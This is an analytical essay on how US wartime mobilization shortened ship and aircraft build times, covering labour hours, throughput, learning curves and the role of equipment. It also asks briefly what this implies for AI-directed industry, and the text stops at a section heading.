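# How far wartime industrial mobilization shortened build times, and what that implies for AI-directed industry

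## The American war production effort and the question it is used to answer

The United States had not fully recovered from the Great Depression in 1940, but by 1945 it had built the world's largest arms industry. American factories made 1,800 military aircraft in 1938, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Corps Expands*, and more than 95,000 in 1944. Merchant shipbuilding grew on a similar scale, and the time needed to build the most common type of cargo ship fell from about 35 weeks to less than six. Historians and economists still study these years because they are a rare case of a rich country trying to make complicated things as fast as it could, with few limits on spending, and keeping records of the work.

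### From foreign orders to the peak

The expansion began when Britain and France, short of aircraft as Germany rearmed, placed large orders with American manufacturers in 1938 and 1939. By 1940 they had ordered more than 6,000 planes and paid for some of the new factory space. Annual capacity for war planes had more than doubled in a year, from about 6,000. In his *Address Delivered by President Roosevelt to the Congress, May 16, 1940*, given six days after Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, President Franklin Roosevelt attributed most of this increase to foreign orders. He then asked for the capacity to build at least 50,000 planes a year.

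Production took a little over two years to reach a rate of 50,000 aircraft a year, or about 4,170 a month. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the Army Air Forces' statistical digest, monthly acceptances were 450 in the month of the speech and first passed 4,170 in August 1942. They fell below that level in October, stayed above it from November, and peaked at 9,086 in March 1944.

Shipbuilding followed a similar course, with a foreign customer again ordering first. In the winter of 1940–41 German submarines and raiders were sinking British merchant ships faster than British yards could replace them. A British mission came to the United States to order 60 freighters, found the established yards full, and had to help create new yards, according to the U.S. Maritime Administration's *The Emergency Shipbuilding Program*. On 3 January 1941 Roosevelt announced 200 more ships of nearly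 the same design, which became known as Liberty ships. In March Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the United States supply its allies without immediate payment. The economic historian Christopher Tassava puts total Lend-Lease aid through 1945 at about $32.5 billion, including $13.8 billion to Britain and $9.5 billion to the Soviet Union.

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the remaining resistance to war work ended. Car companies had been reluctant to convert because they would lose civilian sales to competitors who did not. According to Tassava, they converted fully only in 1942 and contributed substantially to aircraft output only from 1943. Early in 1942 Roosevelt ordered 24 million deadweight tons of merchant shipping in two years (deadweight is the load a ship can carry). That was 21 times what the yards had delivered in 1941, and over the two years they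 delivered more than 27 million.

| Year | Military aircraft accepted | Maritime Commission ships delivered | Millions of deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | – | 28 | 0.3 |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 54 | 0.6 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 103 | 1.2 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 760 | 8.1 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1,949 | 19.3 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1,786 | 16.3 |
| 1945 | 45,377 (to August) | 697 (to June) | 7.0 |

The aircraft column comes from *Aircraft and Equipment* and the ship columns from the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946). Aircraft counts understate the growth in output. More than a third of the planes accepted in 1942 were trainers, compared with 8 percent in 1944. By weight, output rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces.

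Total American munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* puts American output at that time at almost as much as that of all the country's allies and enemies together. Production had not reached a physical limit when it began to fall. The Maritime Commission awarded no more contracts for Liberty ships after April 1944, and the government cut aluminium production that year because it feared a surplus.

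Sources nearly agree on how many aircraft were built during the war but differ widely on ships. The Army Air Forces' table, which includes some Canadian production that the United States paid for, gives 299,230 aircraft from January 1940 to August 1945. *McNair Paper 50*, a National Defense University study, gives 303,717 over almost the same months. For ships, the Maritime Commission's table adds up to 5,377, AJOT's *Book Review* gives 5,777, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Gearing Up for Victory* gives 87,620 "naval vessels". The last figure includes landing craft and harbour patrol boats, each counted the same as a freighter carrying 10,000 tons.

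This growth started from a low base. *McNair Paper 50* denies that there was a production "miracle" and compares farming, where output rose about 25 percent during the war years and more than 28 percent in the peacetime years 1921 to 1925. Some 8.1 million Americans were out of work in 1940, nearly 15 percent of the labour force, and fewer than 700,000 in 1944. The early expansion could draw on idle workers and plants, which economists call *slack*, without taking people away from other production, something a fully employed economy cannot do.

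### The bodies that ran it

The Maritime Commission, a New Deal agency created in 1936, ordered the merchant ships, paid for yards and sent inspectors into them. In 1937 it found 10 American yards able to build ocean-going vessels. By June 1943, according to its *Report to Congress 1943* (1943), 81 yards were in virtually full operation. Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 under Donald Nelson, a former Sears Roebuck executive. The Board decided who got scarce materials, and its Controlled Materials Plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium among industrial users.

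The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal financing body founded in 1940, paid for factories and machine tools and leased them to private manufacturers, who would not have risked their own capital on plants that might be worthless after the war. The Army Air Forces, known as the Air Corps until 1941, bought most of the military aircraft and argued the manufacturers' case in Washington. The Corps of Engineers handled all Army construction from December 1941, including the Alaska Highway.

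None of this machinery was ready when the orders arrived. Gropman counts four mobilization agencies that failed before Pearl Harbor. The government set up the first advisory board in August 1939 and took another 45 months to create the Office of War Mobilization, which oversaw the rest.

### Four measures of speed

Claims that the war made industry "faster" run together quantities that can move separately.

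*Labour hours per unit* are the hours of work that go into one ship, aircraft or building. *Build time* is the calendar time from the start of work on one unit to its completion. A ship that needs 500,000 labour hours takes about 21 weeks to build with 500 people each working 48 hours a week, and about seven weeks with 1,500 people working the same hours in three shifts. The larger workforce cuts build time by two thirds without changing labour hours.

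Measured build time also depends on the starting point. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1999) measures from the laying of the keel to delivery, and finds that build time fell from more than six months for each yard's first ships to thirty days by late 1943. But the Liberty yards did much of their welding in prefabrication areas away from the slipway and lifted finished sections onto the hull, so this measure leaves out any prefabrication done before the keel was laid.

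*Throughput* is the number of units that a yard, a plant or a whole industry completes per month or year. It can rise while both of the other measures stay the same, if someone opens a second yard. *Lead time to first output* is the calendar time from the decision to build a plant, or from the order, to the first usable product. The yards delivered the first two Liberty ships in the last weeks of 1941, almost a year after Roosevelt's announcement. Building those ships took around 35 weeks, so everything that had to come before took three or four months. A forecaster who wants to know how soon a new industry could exist needs the lead time, but the famous Liberty ship figures are build times.

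### The learning curve

Labour hours per unit tend to fall in a regular way as a plant builds more of the same thing. The usual formula is

h(n) = a · n^(−b)

where h(n) is the number of hours that the n-th unit takes, a is the number of hours for the first unit, and b sets how steeply the hours fall. Doubling n multiplies the hours by 2^(−b), whatever n was to begin with. An "80 percent curve" is one where that factor is 0.8, which makes b about 0.32: every doubling of cumulative output cuts the hours per unit by 20 percent. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The hundredth takes about 22,700 and the thousandth about 10,800.

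This formula depends on cumulative output, not calendar time. Hours per unit fall fastest early in a production run, when cumulative output doubles quickly. Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which built the B-24 heavy bomber, made 24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Its cumulative total doubled nearly six times during 1943 but only twice during 1944. On an exact 80 percent curve, the hours per bomber would have dropped by about 72 percent over 1943 and 36 percent over 1944, even though the plant made three times as many aircraft in 1944. These percentages illustrate the curve and are not based on Ford's recorded hours.

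The formula describes a pattern without explaining it. A yard that has built many ships has usually also acquired more cranes and better drawings, so n reflects these as well as practice. Thompson notes that economists attributed the gains in the Liberty yards to "learning by doing" for over fifty years. If hours fall because people have practised, a plant has to build the early, expensive units before it can build the cheap ones. If they fall because of better equipment, spending at the outset could buy much of the improvement before the first unit.

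### Three kinds of delay

A family adding a room to its house can meet all three kinds of delay that matter here. The builders may stand idle for two weeks because the owners have not chosen between two drawings. This is an *organizational delay*, a wait that comes from decisions, contracts, priorities, drawings, scheduling or training, and that better organization could remove with the technology of the day. The window maker may have a ten-week backlog. This is a *capacity delay*, a wait for something else to be produced first. The concrete floor needs about four weeks to reach its design strength, no matter who pours it or how well they plan. This is a *process delay*, a wait set by the process itself.

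Wartime industry had organizational, capacity and process delays. *The Production Record* quotes a study that ranked the time aircraft firms needed to build larger, working management teams among the main limits on the speed of the expansion. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later. Capacity was a problem at the Martin company's bomber plant at Omaha, which was supposed to have all its machine tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half of them. Flight testing is the standard process delay in aviation, and the Army Air Forces shortened it for the B-29 bomber partly by doing the aircraft's service testing in combat.

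Builders can sometimes avoid a capacity delay by choosing a design that doesn't need the scarce part. The fast merchant ships that the Maritime Commission preferred needed finely cut gears for their steam turbines, and gears were scarce. The emergency freighters of the Liberty program therefore used an older type of piston steam engine, which made them slower. The Commission did not have enough turbine-making capacity until the beginning of 1944, so insisting on the faster ships would have meant waiting for much of the war.

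Real delays are hard to sort into these categories, and people at the time disagreed about them. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, told the President that aircraft output was lagging because of bad management. The Army Air Forces replied that materials were short, especially aluminium. Officials at the War Production Board answered that the manufacturers were hoarding metal and ordering it badly. Both sides seem to have been partly right. After the summer of 1943, with the Controlled Materials Plan in force, aluminium held up aircraft production only in isolated cases. *The Production Record* credits the plan and technical advances in working the metal, and new capacity that the government had sponsored in 1941 was presumably arriving too. The aluminium shortage that factory managers experienced was partly a failure to distribute the existing supply.

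### The question

If the war removed delays that people had thought were fixed, how much of today's build time could an AI-directed industry remove? In such an industry, AI systems would do the planning, engineering and scheduling, while people or robots did the physical work. The most obvious delays for these systems to reduce are organizational. They could also shorten capacity delays by allocating scarce goods better, but someone would still have to make any missing machine tools. A process delay can be shortened only by changing the process.

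The maximum speedup from removing organizational delay therefore depends on the delay's share of the time it takes to build a factory. Removing all of it would double the speed of construction if the share is half, and make construction ten times as fast if the share is nine tenths.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, and that a stock of robots able to build more robots might at first double in about a year. The second estimate relies on how fast factories can be built. Forethought treats one to two years as normal today and expects much faster schedules to cost far more, but notes that very ambitious factories have been built in less than a year when people were really trying.

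## Production statistics: how many hours, how many days, how many units

Liberty ships are the best example of labour hours, build time and throughput changing separately. From 1941 onwards, sixteen yards built nearly the same freighter, and each had to report the work on every ship to the Maritime Commission. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*, published in May 1945, covers 2,404 of these ships and groups each yard's ships in tens by order of delivery. On average, a ship took 604,000 labour hours, and 62 days from keel laying to delivery.

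### Hours fell by half and days by three quarters

Nine of the yards delivered at least 100 Liberties each. Each yard's first ten ships took an average of 1,067,000 labor hours per ship, and ships 91 to 100 took 540,000. Between those two groups, the time from keel laying to delivery fell from 205 days to 51.

Fewer labour hours explain only part of the drop from 205 days to 51. Halving the hours per ship and changing nothing else would have cut the time to about 104 days. The yards also put about twice as many hours into each ship per day. Dividing total hours by the days between keel laying and delivery gives roughly 5,200 hours a day for the early ships and 10,600 for the later ones. Some of that increase is an artefact, because prefabrication done before the keel was laid counts towards the hours but not the days.

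The Bureau's text gives larger reductions in hours per ship, to 41 percent of the starting level by the tenth group of ten ships and 29 percent by the thirtieth. These figures overstate the improvement because the starting level, 1,310,000 hours, is the average for the first ten ships of all sixteen yards, and the yards that went on to build a hundred or three hundred ships had needed fewer hours than the others from the beginning. Compared with their own first ten ships, the nine large yards needed 51 percent of the hours by the tenth group, and the four yards that reached a thirtieth group needed 37 percent by then. For the whole program, hours per Liberty ship in December 1944 were 45 percent of their December 1941 level.

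The Maritime Commission also announced average build times to the press. In the table, the 1942 figures up to September come from a Washington cable, *All-Time Record*, and the October and November figures come from Northern Advocate's *Shipbuilding Record* (1942). The January 1943 figure comes from The North Carolina Shipbuilder (1943), a shipyard's newspaper. The last build time comes from a naval history site, Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021). The tonnage figures come from the Bureau and include merchant ships of every type.

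| Delivered in | Average Liberty, keel to delivery (days) | Merchant ships delivered per month (thousand deadweight tons) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1942 | 241 | 198 |
| August 1942 | 83 | 753 |
| September 1942 | 70 | 1,016 |
| October 1942 | 66 | 890 |
| November 1942 | 56 | 893 |
| January 1943 | 53 | 1,008 |
| September–December 1943 | 41–42 | 1,663–2,057 |

The first row covers at most 18 Liberties, since it totals only 198,000 tons, and builders were still working on the yards while those ships were under construction. The Commission had estimated 105 days per ship when it signed the original contracts, so a comparison that starts from 241 days uses a figure the Commission did not expect to last.

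Between September 1942 and January 1943 the average build time fell by a quarter, but monthly output did not rise. Liberty deliveries fell from some 1,240 in 1943, or about 3.4 a day by Naval Gazing's figure, to 720 in 1944, as the Commission switched yards to the faster Victory ship and to military types. The yards had not become slower. According to Thompson, the last Liberty from Richmond No. 2, one of the construction magnate Henry Kaiser's Californian yards, took 27 days from keel to delivery, and the last from his Oregon yard took 25.

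Whether total merchant ship output rose or fell between 1943 and 1944 depends on the unit. Deliveries fell by about three million tons in cargo capacity but rose by 144,700 tons in the weight of the ships themselves. The two measures moved in opposite directions because many of the ships delivered in 1944 were military types with little cargo capacity for their size.

### Moving work off the building way

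A building way is the sloping berth where workers lay a ship's keel and later launch the hull. In a traditional yard, workers did most of the assembly there, riveting on one piece of steel at a time. Each way holds one ship at a time, so a yard's output depends on how many ways it has and how long each hull stays on one.

The Liberty yards did most of the assembly away from the building way. Thompson describes a layout like a conveyor belt, with steel plate entering on the inland side. Workers in the prefabrication area cut the plate and welded it into large sections. Rail wagons or mobile cranes took the sections to the way, where bigger cranes lifted them onto the hull for the final welds. After the launch, the ship went to a nearby outfitting dock for painting, joinery, wiring, rigging and lifeboats. Workers typically laid another keel on the empty way within 24 hours.

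Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* describes how the Richmond yards were building deckhouses, the three-storey accommodation blocks, on a moving assembly line by late 1942. Cranes turned the pieces over so that welders could keep working down onto a flat surface, which is far easier than welding a wall or a ceiling. Pipefitters assembled the engine-room piping in a mock engine room, around a full-size wooden dummy engine, while other crews were still working on the hull.

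Prefabricating large sections would not have worked well with the methods of the First World War. Workers had to punch, drill and ream thousands of holes for a riveted hull and line up the plates much more exactly than for welding. Two men with air hammers then closed each red-hot rivet. Cranes could lift only a few tons, so sections had to be small. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Liberty yards with the lowest labour hours had cranes that could lift 80 tons, compared with the more usual 20, and could finish an entire deckhouse on land before laying the keel.

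Prefabrication shortens a ship's time on the slipway much more than it reduces total labour hours, because it mostly moves work elsewhere. Several shops can work on different sections at once, while crews inside a hull compete for space. Suppose, in an invented example, that a ship needs 500,000 hours of labour and a hull on the slipway has room for 10,000 hours of work a day. Building the whole ship there takes 50 days. If the yard moves 300,000 of those hours to inland shops, where easier welding cuts them by 10 percent, the ship spends 20 days on the slipway and takes 470,000 hours in total. Slipway time falls by 60 percent and labour by 6 percent. Real yards also saved hours in other ways, but their slipway time still fell by a larger percentage than their labour.

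Naval Gazing reports that average time on the way fell 80 percent between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth, a round being one ship from each of the yard's ways. It also reports that the average ship of 1943 took 35 days to fabricate, 40 days on the way and 10 days to fit out. The build time for that ship is therefore 85 days from the start of fabrication to completion, 50 from keel laying to completion, or 40 from keel laying to launch.

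The stopping point matters most for the early ships. The first three rows below come from Shipbuilding History's ship-by-ship lists, *Oregon Shipbuilding*, *California Shipbuilding* and *Todd Houston Shipbuilding*, and the fourth comes from *The North Carolina Shipbuilder*.

| Ship or yard | Keel to launch (days) | Launch to delivery (days) | Keel to delivery (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, first ship | 153 | 100 | 253 |
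| California (Calship), first ship | 126 | 147 | 273 |
| Todd Houston, first ship | 254 | 59 | 313 |
| North Carolina, average for January 1943 | 32.3 | 11.2 | 43.5 |

Calship launched its first ship in half the time Todd Houston needed, but delivered it only 13 percent faster. A yard can always shorten the time to launch by putting a less complete hull into the water and finishing it at the dock. The North Carolina yard's first nine ships averaged 249 days from keel to delivery, and the yard cut this to 43.5 days in slightly less than a year.

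### Ways, days and ships a year

A simple identity connects these figures:

units in progress = throughput × build time

If a yard completes two ships a week and each takes ten weeks, it has 20 ships under construction at any moment. This relationship, called Little's law in queueing theory, holds for any system that runs at a steady rate, as long as the count of units in progress and the build time use the same start and end points.

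The identity is most useful for a shipyard when the ways are treated as the units in progress. A yard with 12 ways, each occupied for 60 days per ship, launches 12 × 365 / 60 = 73 ships a year. If the time on the way fell to 30 days, the same yard would launch 146. It would also launch 146 if it kept the 60 days and built 12 more ways, so nobody could tell from the annual total which change had been made.

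The Oregon yard both added ways and shortened the time each ship spent on them. It began with 8 ways and expanded to 11. At the 153 days its first ship spent on the way, 8 ways could have launched about 19 ships a year and 11 ways about 26. In mid-1943 the yard kept up a pace of one ship per way every 17 days, which over a full year would have come to about 236 ships. The extra ways multiplied capacity by 1.4, and the shorter time on the ways multiplied it by nine. Time magazine reported an intermediate stage, when Kaiser said that Oregon would deliver twelve Liberties in a month from its eleven ways, or about 27 days per hull on each way.

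Nationally, launching 3.4 ships a day in 1943 would have required about 136 ways at 40 days per ship, compared with about 520 at 153 days. Faster work on the ways therefore greatly reduced the shipyard capacity the country had to build.

The identity also helps explain the delivery figures for autumn 1942. The yards delivered 67 Liberties in September at an average of 70 days, and 68 in November at 56 days. At a steady rate, about 157 ships would have been between keel and delivery in September and 127 in November. The rate was not steady, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that the yards were delivering about the same number of ships with fewer under construction at once.

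The labour hours a yard needs per year are the number of ships it launches times the labour hours per ship. At 500,000 hours per ship, the 12-way yard needs 36.5 million hours to launch 73 ships, or about 15,000 people working 48 hours a week for 50 weeks. Halving each ship's time on the way would let the yard launch 146 ships a year, but it would then need about 30,000 people unless the hours per ship also fell.

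Employment in all American shipyards, including naval and repair work, rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to 556,000 in December 1941 and 1,723,000 in December 1943. It fell by about 268,000 during 1944, but the yards stayed nearly on schedule, which the Bureau attributes to rising productivity.

### The spread between yards

The Bureau's tables identify yards only by letter. Yard B had the best averages, 413,000 hours and 41 days per ship over 351 ships (Thompson gives the same number of ships for Richmond No. 2). Yard P had the worst, 2,261,000 hours and 208 days. The gap is fivefold in both measures, but the comparison is unfair because Yard P delivered only 11 Liberties before changing over to other ships, so all of its Liberties were early ones, which took the most labor and time. For the first ten ships from each yard, the average ranges from 740,000 to 2,347,000 hours, about a threefold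 gap.

Yards that used less labour per ship did not always build faster. Yard H averaged 478,000 labour hours and 65 days per ship, while Yard G averaged 535,000 hours and 48 days. Yard O used 42 percent more labour per ship than Yard N but delivered in 112 days instead of 138. Build time was not proportional to labour hours across ship types either. One cargo version of the Victory ship took about 11 percent more labour hours than the average Liberty but 105 days instead of 62. Destroyer escorts, small warships for protecting convoys, took 45 percent more labour hours than Liberties and three times as long to build.

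A wartime memorandum, *Relative Efficiency of Ship Yards Building Liberty Ships*, ranked the yards by the share of each contract they had completed by September 1942. Among yards with contracts from October 1941, the fastest had completed 81 percent of the work and the slowest 28 percent. The California and Oregon yards ranked fastest overall, and South Portland, in Maine, ranked slowest. This measure reflects a yard's earlier orders as well as its speed. Richmond No. 2 had completed 1.9 percent of a contract from March 1942 because it was still busy with earlier orders, and the memorandum warns against drawing conclusions from that figure. Site, equipment and experience all contributed to the real differences in speed, but economists still disagree about how much each contributed.

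### The *Robert E. Peary*

The Liberty ship *Robert E. Peary* had the most famous build time of the war. The Richmond No. 2 yard launched it in November 1942, 4 days and about 15 hours after laying the keel. The yard delivered it 7 days, 14 hours and 32 minutes after laying the keel, according to *Liberty Ship Robert E Peary being launched* (Rickard, 2025). The attempt grew out of a rivalry between Kaiser's yards. In September the Oregon yard had launched a Liberty ship in ten days, and Richmond's workers had begun preparing to beat that time before their manager, Clay Bedford, found out by coming across a misplaced bulkhead.

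According to Invention & Technology, workers had finished more than half of the ship's welding and riveting before assembly officially began. The ship reached the slipway as 97 large sections, including a bow in two pieces, with the name already painted on it, and a stern in three. Assembly started just after midnight on a Sunday. Crews finished the bottom shell two hours later and had the engine in place by noon. Half of the steel was in place after one day, and the hull was complete up to the upper deck after two. On the third day crews added the superstructure, with inkwells, coat hangers and mirrors already inside, and on the fourth they painted and wired the ship.

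The average Liberty delivered that month had taken 56 days from keel laying to delivery, more than seven times as long as the *Peary*. Thompson calls the *Peary* a publicity stunt and gives 25 days for the next fastest ship from the same yard. The shortest time in the Bureau's tables for any yard is 21 days, so they appear to leave the *Peary* out.

Invention & Technology defends the *Peary*'s record by arguing that the ship took thousands fewer labour hours than earlier Liberties, even with the special preparations, and that the average time on the slipway then dropped by almost a quarter. The second point is weak because the national average from keel to delivery also fell by a quarter between September 1942 and January 1943, and most of the yards in that average were not involved with the *Peary*. The labour saving was also small next to the reduction in days, since a Liberty normally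 took several hundred thousand hours.

A shortage of labour alone would have prevented the yard from keeping up this pace all year. If Richmond No. 2 had launched a ship from each of its 12 ways every 4.6 days, it would have launched about 940 ships a year. At the yard's average of 413,000 hours of labour per ship, that would have taken around 390 million hours, or some 160,000 full-time workers. Bedford recalled having 96,000 across the whole complex of four yards.

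### What the famous figures measure

Most of the spectacular claims about Liberty ships concern the number of days they took to build. Many accounts cite a fall from about 35 weeks to less than six, which is the average time from keel laying to delivery. Maritime Reporter (2014) appears to measure the same interval when it compares 244 days at the start of the war with 30 to 42 at the peak, a gain of six to eight times. Invention & Technology reports that yards cut "average construction time" by about 80 percent in two years but does not define the term, and the figure fits both keel to delivery and time on the way (keel laying to launch).

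Some figures describe a single ship. SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships* says that the time to build a Liberty at Bethlehem-Fairfield, a yard in Baltimore, "dropped to as little as 28 days", but doesn't say which stages of construction that covers. Thompson's table gives 28 days as that yard's record from keel laying to delivery, and 40 days for its last ship. The same page has the *Peary* at sea with a full cargo seven days after its keel was laid, half a day before the delivery time Rickard gives.

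Other comparisons use a target instead of a result. Time magazine compared the 309 days that West Coast yards had averaged in the First World War, from keel laying to delivery, with a "standard time" of 105 days for the larger Liberty ship. That is nearly three times as fast, but the standard time was the Commission's estimate. Actual build times were far longer at first and far shorter later.

The reported gains in output are larger still. Merchant deliveries by tonnage were ten times higher in December 1943 than in January 1942, but this reflects new yards, more ways and a shipyard workforce that tripled in two years, as well as faster work. Labour hours improved least. Hours per Liberty ship fell by a factor of about 2.2 across the program. Even at Yard B, which improved most among the yards that built more than 300 ships, they fell by a factor of about 3.7 between the first ten ships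 and the thirtieth group of ten.

The relevant figure depends on what is scarce. If berths are scarce, it is the number of days each ship spends on the way. If everyone already has a job, it is labour hours per ship, which improved only two- or threefold during the war, compared with six- or eightfold for days.

### A bomber an hour

Ford's promise of "a bomber an hour" at Willow Run referred to throughput, although people sometimes repeat it as if the plant built each B-24 in an hour. On an assembly line with 30 stations that releases one aircraft an hour, each aircraft spends 30 working hours on the line, and its parts take much longer to make. Willow Run produced 3,991 bombers in 1944, or about 11 a day. That total would be the same whether each bomber took 30 days from first part to acceptance or 60, but the plant and its stores would hold around 330 unfinished bombers at any time in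 the first case and around 650 in the second.

Annual output is also a poor guide to the labour each unit took. Willow Run's output grew 166-fold between 1942 and 1944, but an 80 percent learning curve would have cut the hours per bomber by a factor of less than six, so most of the increase had to come from more people and more machines.

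## Statistical studies of the Liberty shipyards: learning, capital and quality

The Liberty yards cut labour hours per ship by half or more. Economists disagree about how much of the fall came from practice, how much from hurried welding, and how much from cranes and floor space that a yard could have bought at the start.

### Hours and cumulative output

The usual starting point is Searle (1946), *Productivity changes in selected wartime shipbuilding programs*, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics first printed in its monthly journal in December 1945. Searle compared yards one by one and found that labour hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent with each doubling of a yard's cumulative output. The Bureau's figures for the nine largest Liberty yards fit that range. Their average labour hours per ship halved between the first ten ships and the tenth group of ten, a little over four doublings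 later, which is a fall of about 15 percent per doubling.

Twenty years later the economist Leonard Rapping turned this pattern into a standard case of learning by doing. He pooled monthly data from fifteen yards and estimated an equation of the form

y = A · e^(λt) · W^α · L^β · Y^γ

where y is a yard's deliveries in a month, W is the number of its building ways, L is the hours its employees worked, and Y is everything the yard had delivered before that month. The term e^(λt) allows for steady improvement with calendar time. The exponent γ is the learning effect, and it averaged 0.23 over six regressions. A yard that had doubled its past output therefore delivered about 17 percent more from the same ways and the same labour, which is the same as using 15 percent fewer hours per ton.

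Calendar time made no significant difference once Rapping included past output in his regressions. This counts against the idea that yards improved simply because better methods spread through the industry over time. Rapping urged "extreme caution" about his results, but later economists mostly ignored the warning. Robert Lucas wrote in 1993 that the Liberty evidence was exceptional for "the cleanness of the experiment". Sixteen yards had built large numbers of one design for one customer, so experience seemed the likely reason for any change between the first ship and the hundredth.

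### How equipment can pass for learning

Rapping had no data on equipment, so he used the number of ways as a proxy for all of a yard's capital. Most yards settled their number of ways early but kept adding larger cranes, welding machines and prefabrication sheds. A yard's equipment and its cumulative output therefore rose together, and of the two, Rapping's equation included only output.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts hours per ship by 5 percent through practice, and each 50 percent increase in a yard's cranes cuts them by 16 percent. One yard buys 50 percent more cranes every time its cumulative output doubles, another never buys any, and a third starts with all the cranes that the first will eventually own.

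| Ships built so far | Cranes added as output grows | No cranes added | All cranes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 hours | 1,000,000 | 593,000 |
| 20 | 798,000 | 950,000 | 563,000 |
| 40 | 637,000 | 903,000 | 535,000 |
| 80 | 508,000 | 857,000 | 508,000 |

A statistician who sees only the yard that kept buying cranes, and has no record of the cranes, will find a textbook 80 percent learning curve. Three quarters of the effect is really equipment. In logarithms, suppose the true relationship is

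ln h = a − b · ln Y − c · ln K

where h is hours per ship and K is equipment, and suppose the yard adds equipment in step with output, so that ln K = d + δ · ln Y. A regression of h on Y alone then gives a slope of b + c·δ in place of b. In the example b is 0.07 and c·δ is 0.25.

Adding K to the regression solves the problem only if K and Y don't always change together. In the invented yard they always do, so no statistical method could separate their effects using that yard alone. A researcher would also need data from the other two yards.

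### Rebuilding the equipment record

Peter Thompson went to the National Archives to find the missing data on capital. He reported his first results in a 1997 working paper on a single yard, the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles, which built 336 Liberties. Calship had to send the Maritime Commission its expenses for each ship every fifteen days. Auditors stationed in the yard checked them, and Thompson took the labour hours for each ship from their worksheets. He measured equipment from the Commission's approvals of spending on the yard.

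The Commission approved $9.1 million for Calship's ways and supporting buildings in the first months of 1941, a third of what it eventually approved. In January 1942, after the yard had laid nineteen keels, the Commission added $2.8 million for more prefabrication buildings and automatic welding. In June, after fifty keels, it added $1.9 million, largely for cranes that could lift bigger sections. Smaller approvals came to $8.2 million, and in April 1943 a further $4.7 million went mainly towards converting the yard to Victory ships. The correlation between cumulative approvals and cumulative output, both in logarithms, was 0.91. When Thompson estimated Rapping's equation on Calship's data, the exponent on past output was 0.30. When he replaced past output with the approvals, their exponent was 0.34.

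Equipment also differed between yards. Thompson compared four yards that were more productive than average by their twelfth round of ships with three that were less productive.

| Per building way | Four more productive yards | Three less productive yards |
|---|---|---|
| Crane capacity (tons) | 41.4 | 27.0 |
| Machinery and equipment | $682,000 | $558,000 |
| Prefabrication area (square feet) | 44,500 | 27,700 |

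The sample is only seven yards, and more capital did not always go with higher productivity. Bethlehem-Fairfield, in the less productive group, had the most expensive machinery of the seven. It also had about the same crane capacity per way as Calship, and more prefabrication space.

One objection is that the investment was itself a kind of learning, because managers who have built fifty ships know what equipment they lack. Admiral Howard Vickery, who ran shipbuilding at the Maritime Commission, told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". Thompson replies that the Commission approved the January 1942 expansion on the day it gave Calship a contract for 109 more ships, and the June expansion on the day of a contract for 60 more. Officials justified the spending by the need to speed up the enlarged program. This is good evidence about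 why the money arrived when it did, but weaker evidence about what the yard bought with it, which could still have depended on experience.

### How much learning is left

The working paper ends with an account of where Calship's gains came from. Thompson sets aside the first twenty ships, because workers built them while the yard was unfinished, and attributes the whole 45 percent fall in hours over that first year to the yard's completion. For the later ships, he relates hours per ship to equipment and employment. By the end of the program, added equipment had cut labour requirements by 70 percent, while growth in employment had raised them by 30 percent. The unexplained share of the reduction averaged about 5 percent and never exceeded 10 percent. He concludes that the exercise "has left no room for learning by doing".

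That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. None of the productivity regressions in the working paper includes both equipment and cumulative output, so they don't test learning against equipment as an explanation. The preferred estimate also uses cumulative output as a statistical stand-in for equipment, to correct for errors in the equipment series. This correction is valid only if past output has no effect of its own on hours, which is the point in dispute.

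The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. It implies that 1 percent more equipment cut hours per ship by 1.6 percent. Taken literally, doubling both the workforce and the equipment would have quadrupled output. Some of that effect presumably came from other things that improved while the equipment was arriving, most obviously practice. Thompson admits that the equipment series is also partly guesswork. He assumed that approved money turned into working equipment at $1 million a month, so the series rises in a straight line whenever approved money was waiting, regardless of what the yard actually received.

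Thompson made a weaker claim in his 2001 *Journal of Political Economy* article, which reports that estimates of the learning rate are sensitive to whether the equipment data are included. That leaves learning smaller than Rapping thought and harder to measure, but still present. The 1997 conclusion applies to one yard and does not represent the whole literature.

Yards learned partly from each other. According to Frederic Lane, the historian of the shipbuilding program, Vickery travelled from yard to yard telling each what the others were doing better. In a second 2001 article, Rebecca Thornton and Peter Thompson extended the analysis to other yards and ship types to measure this learning between yards. They found that it contributed to productivity, although one yard's experience did little for any other single yard.

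Lafond, Farmer and Greenwald (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied wartime military products generally. In peacetime, falling costs lower prices and raise sales, so high output can be a result of falling costs as well as a cause. During the war, the government ordered what the fighting required, whatever it cost. Lafond and his coauthors attribute about half of the fall in costs to accumulated experience and half to a trend over time. Rapping had allowed for such a trend and found that it made no significant difference, but he studied only one type of ship. The trend can also include the effects of other changes, such as new equipment. If half is roughly right for ships, Searle's 12 to 24 percent per doubling would fall to about 6 to 12 percent.

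### Ships that broke

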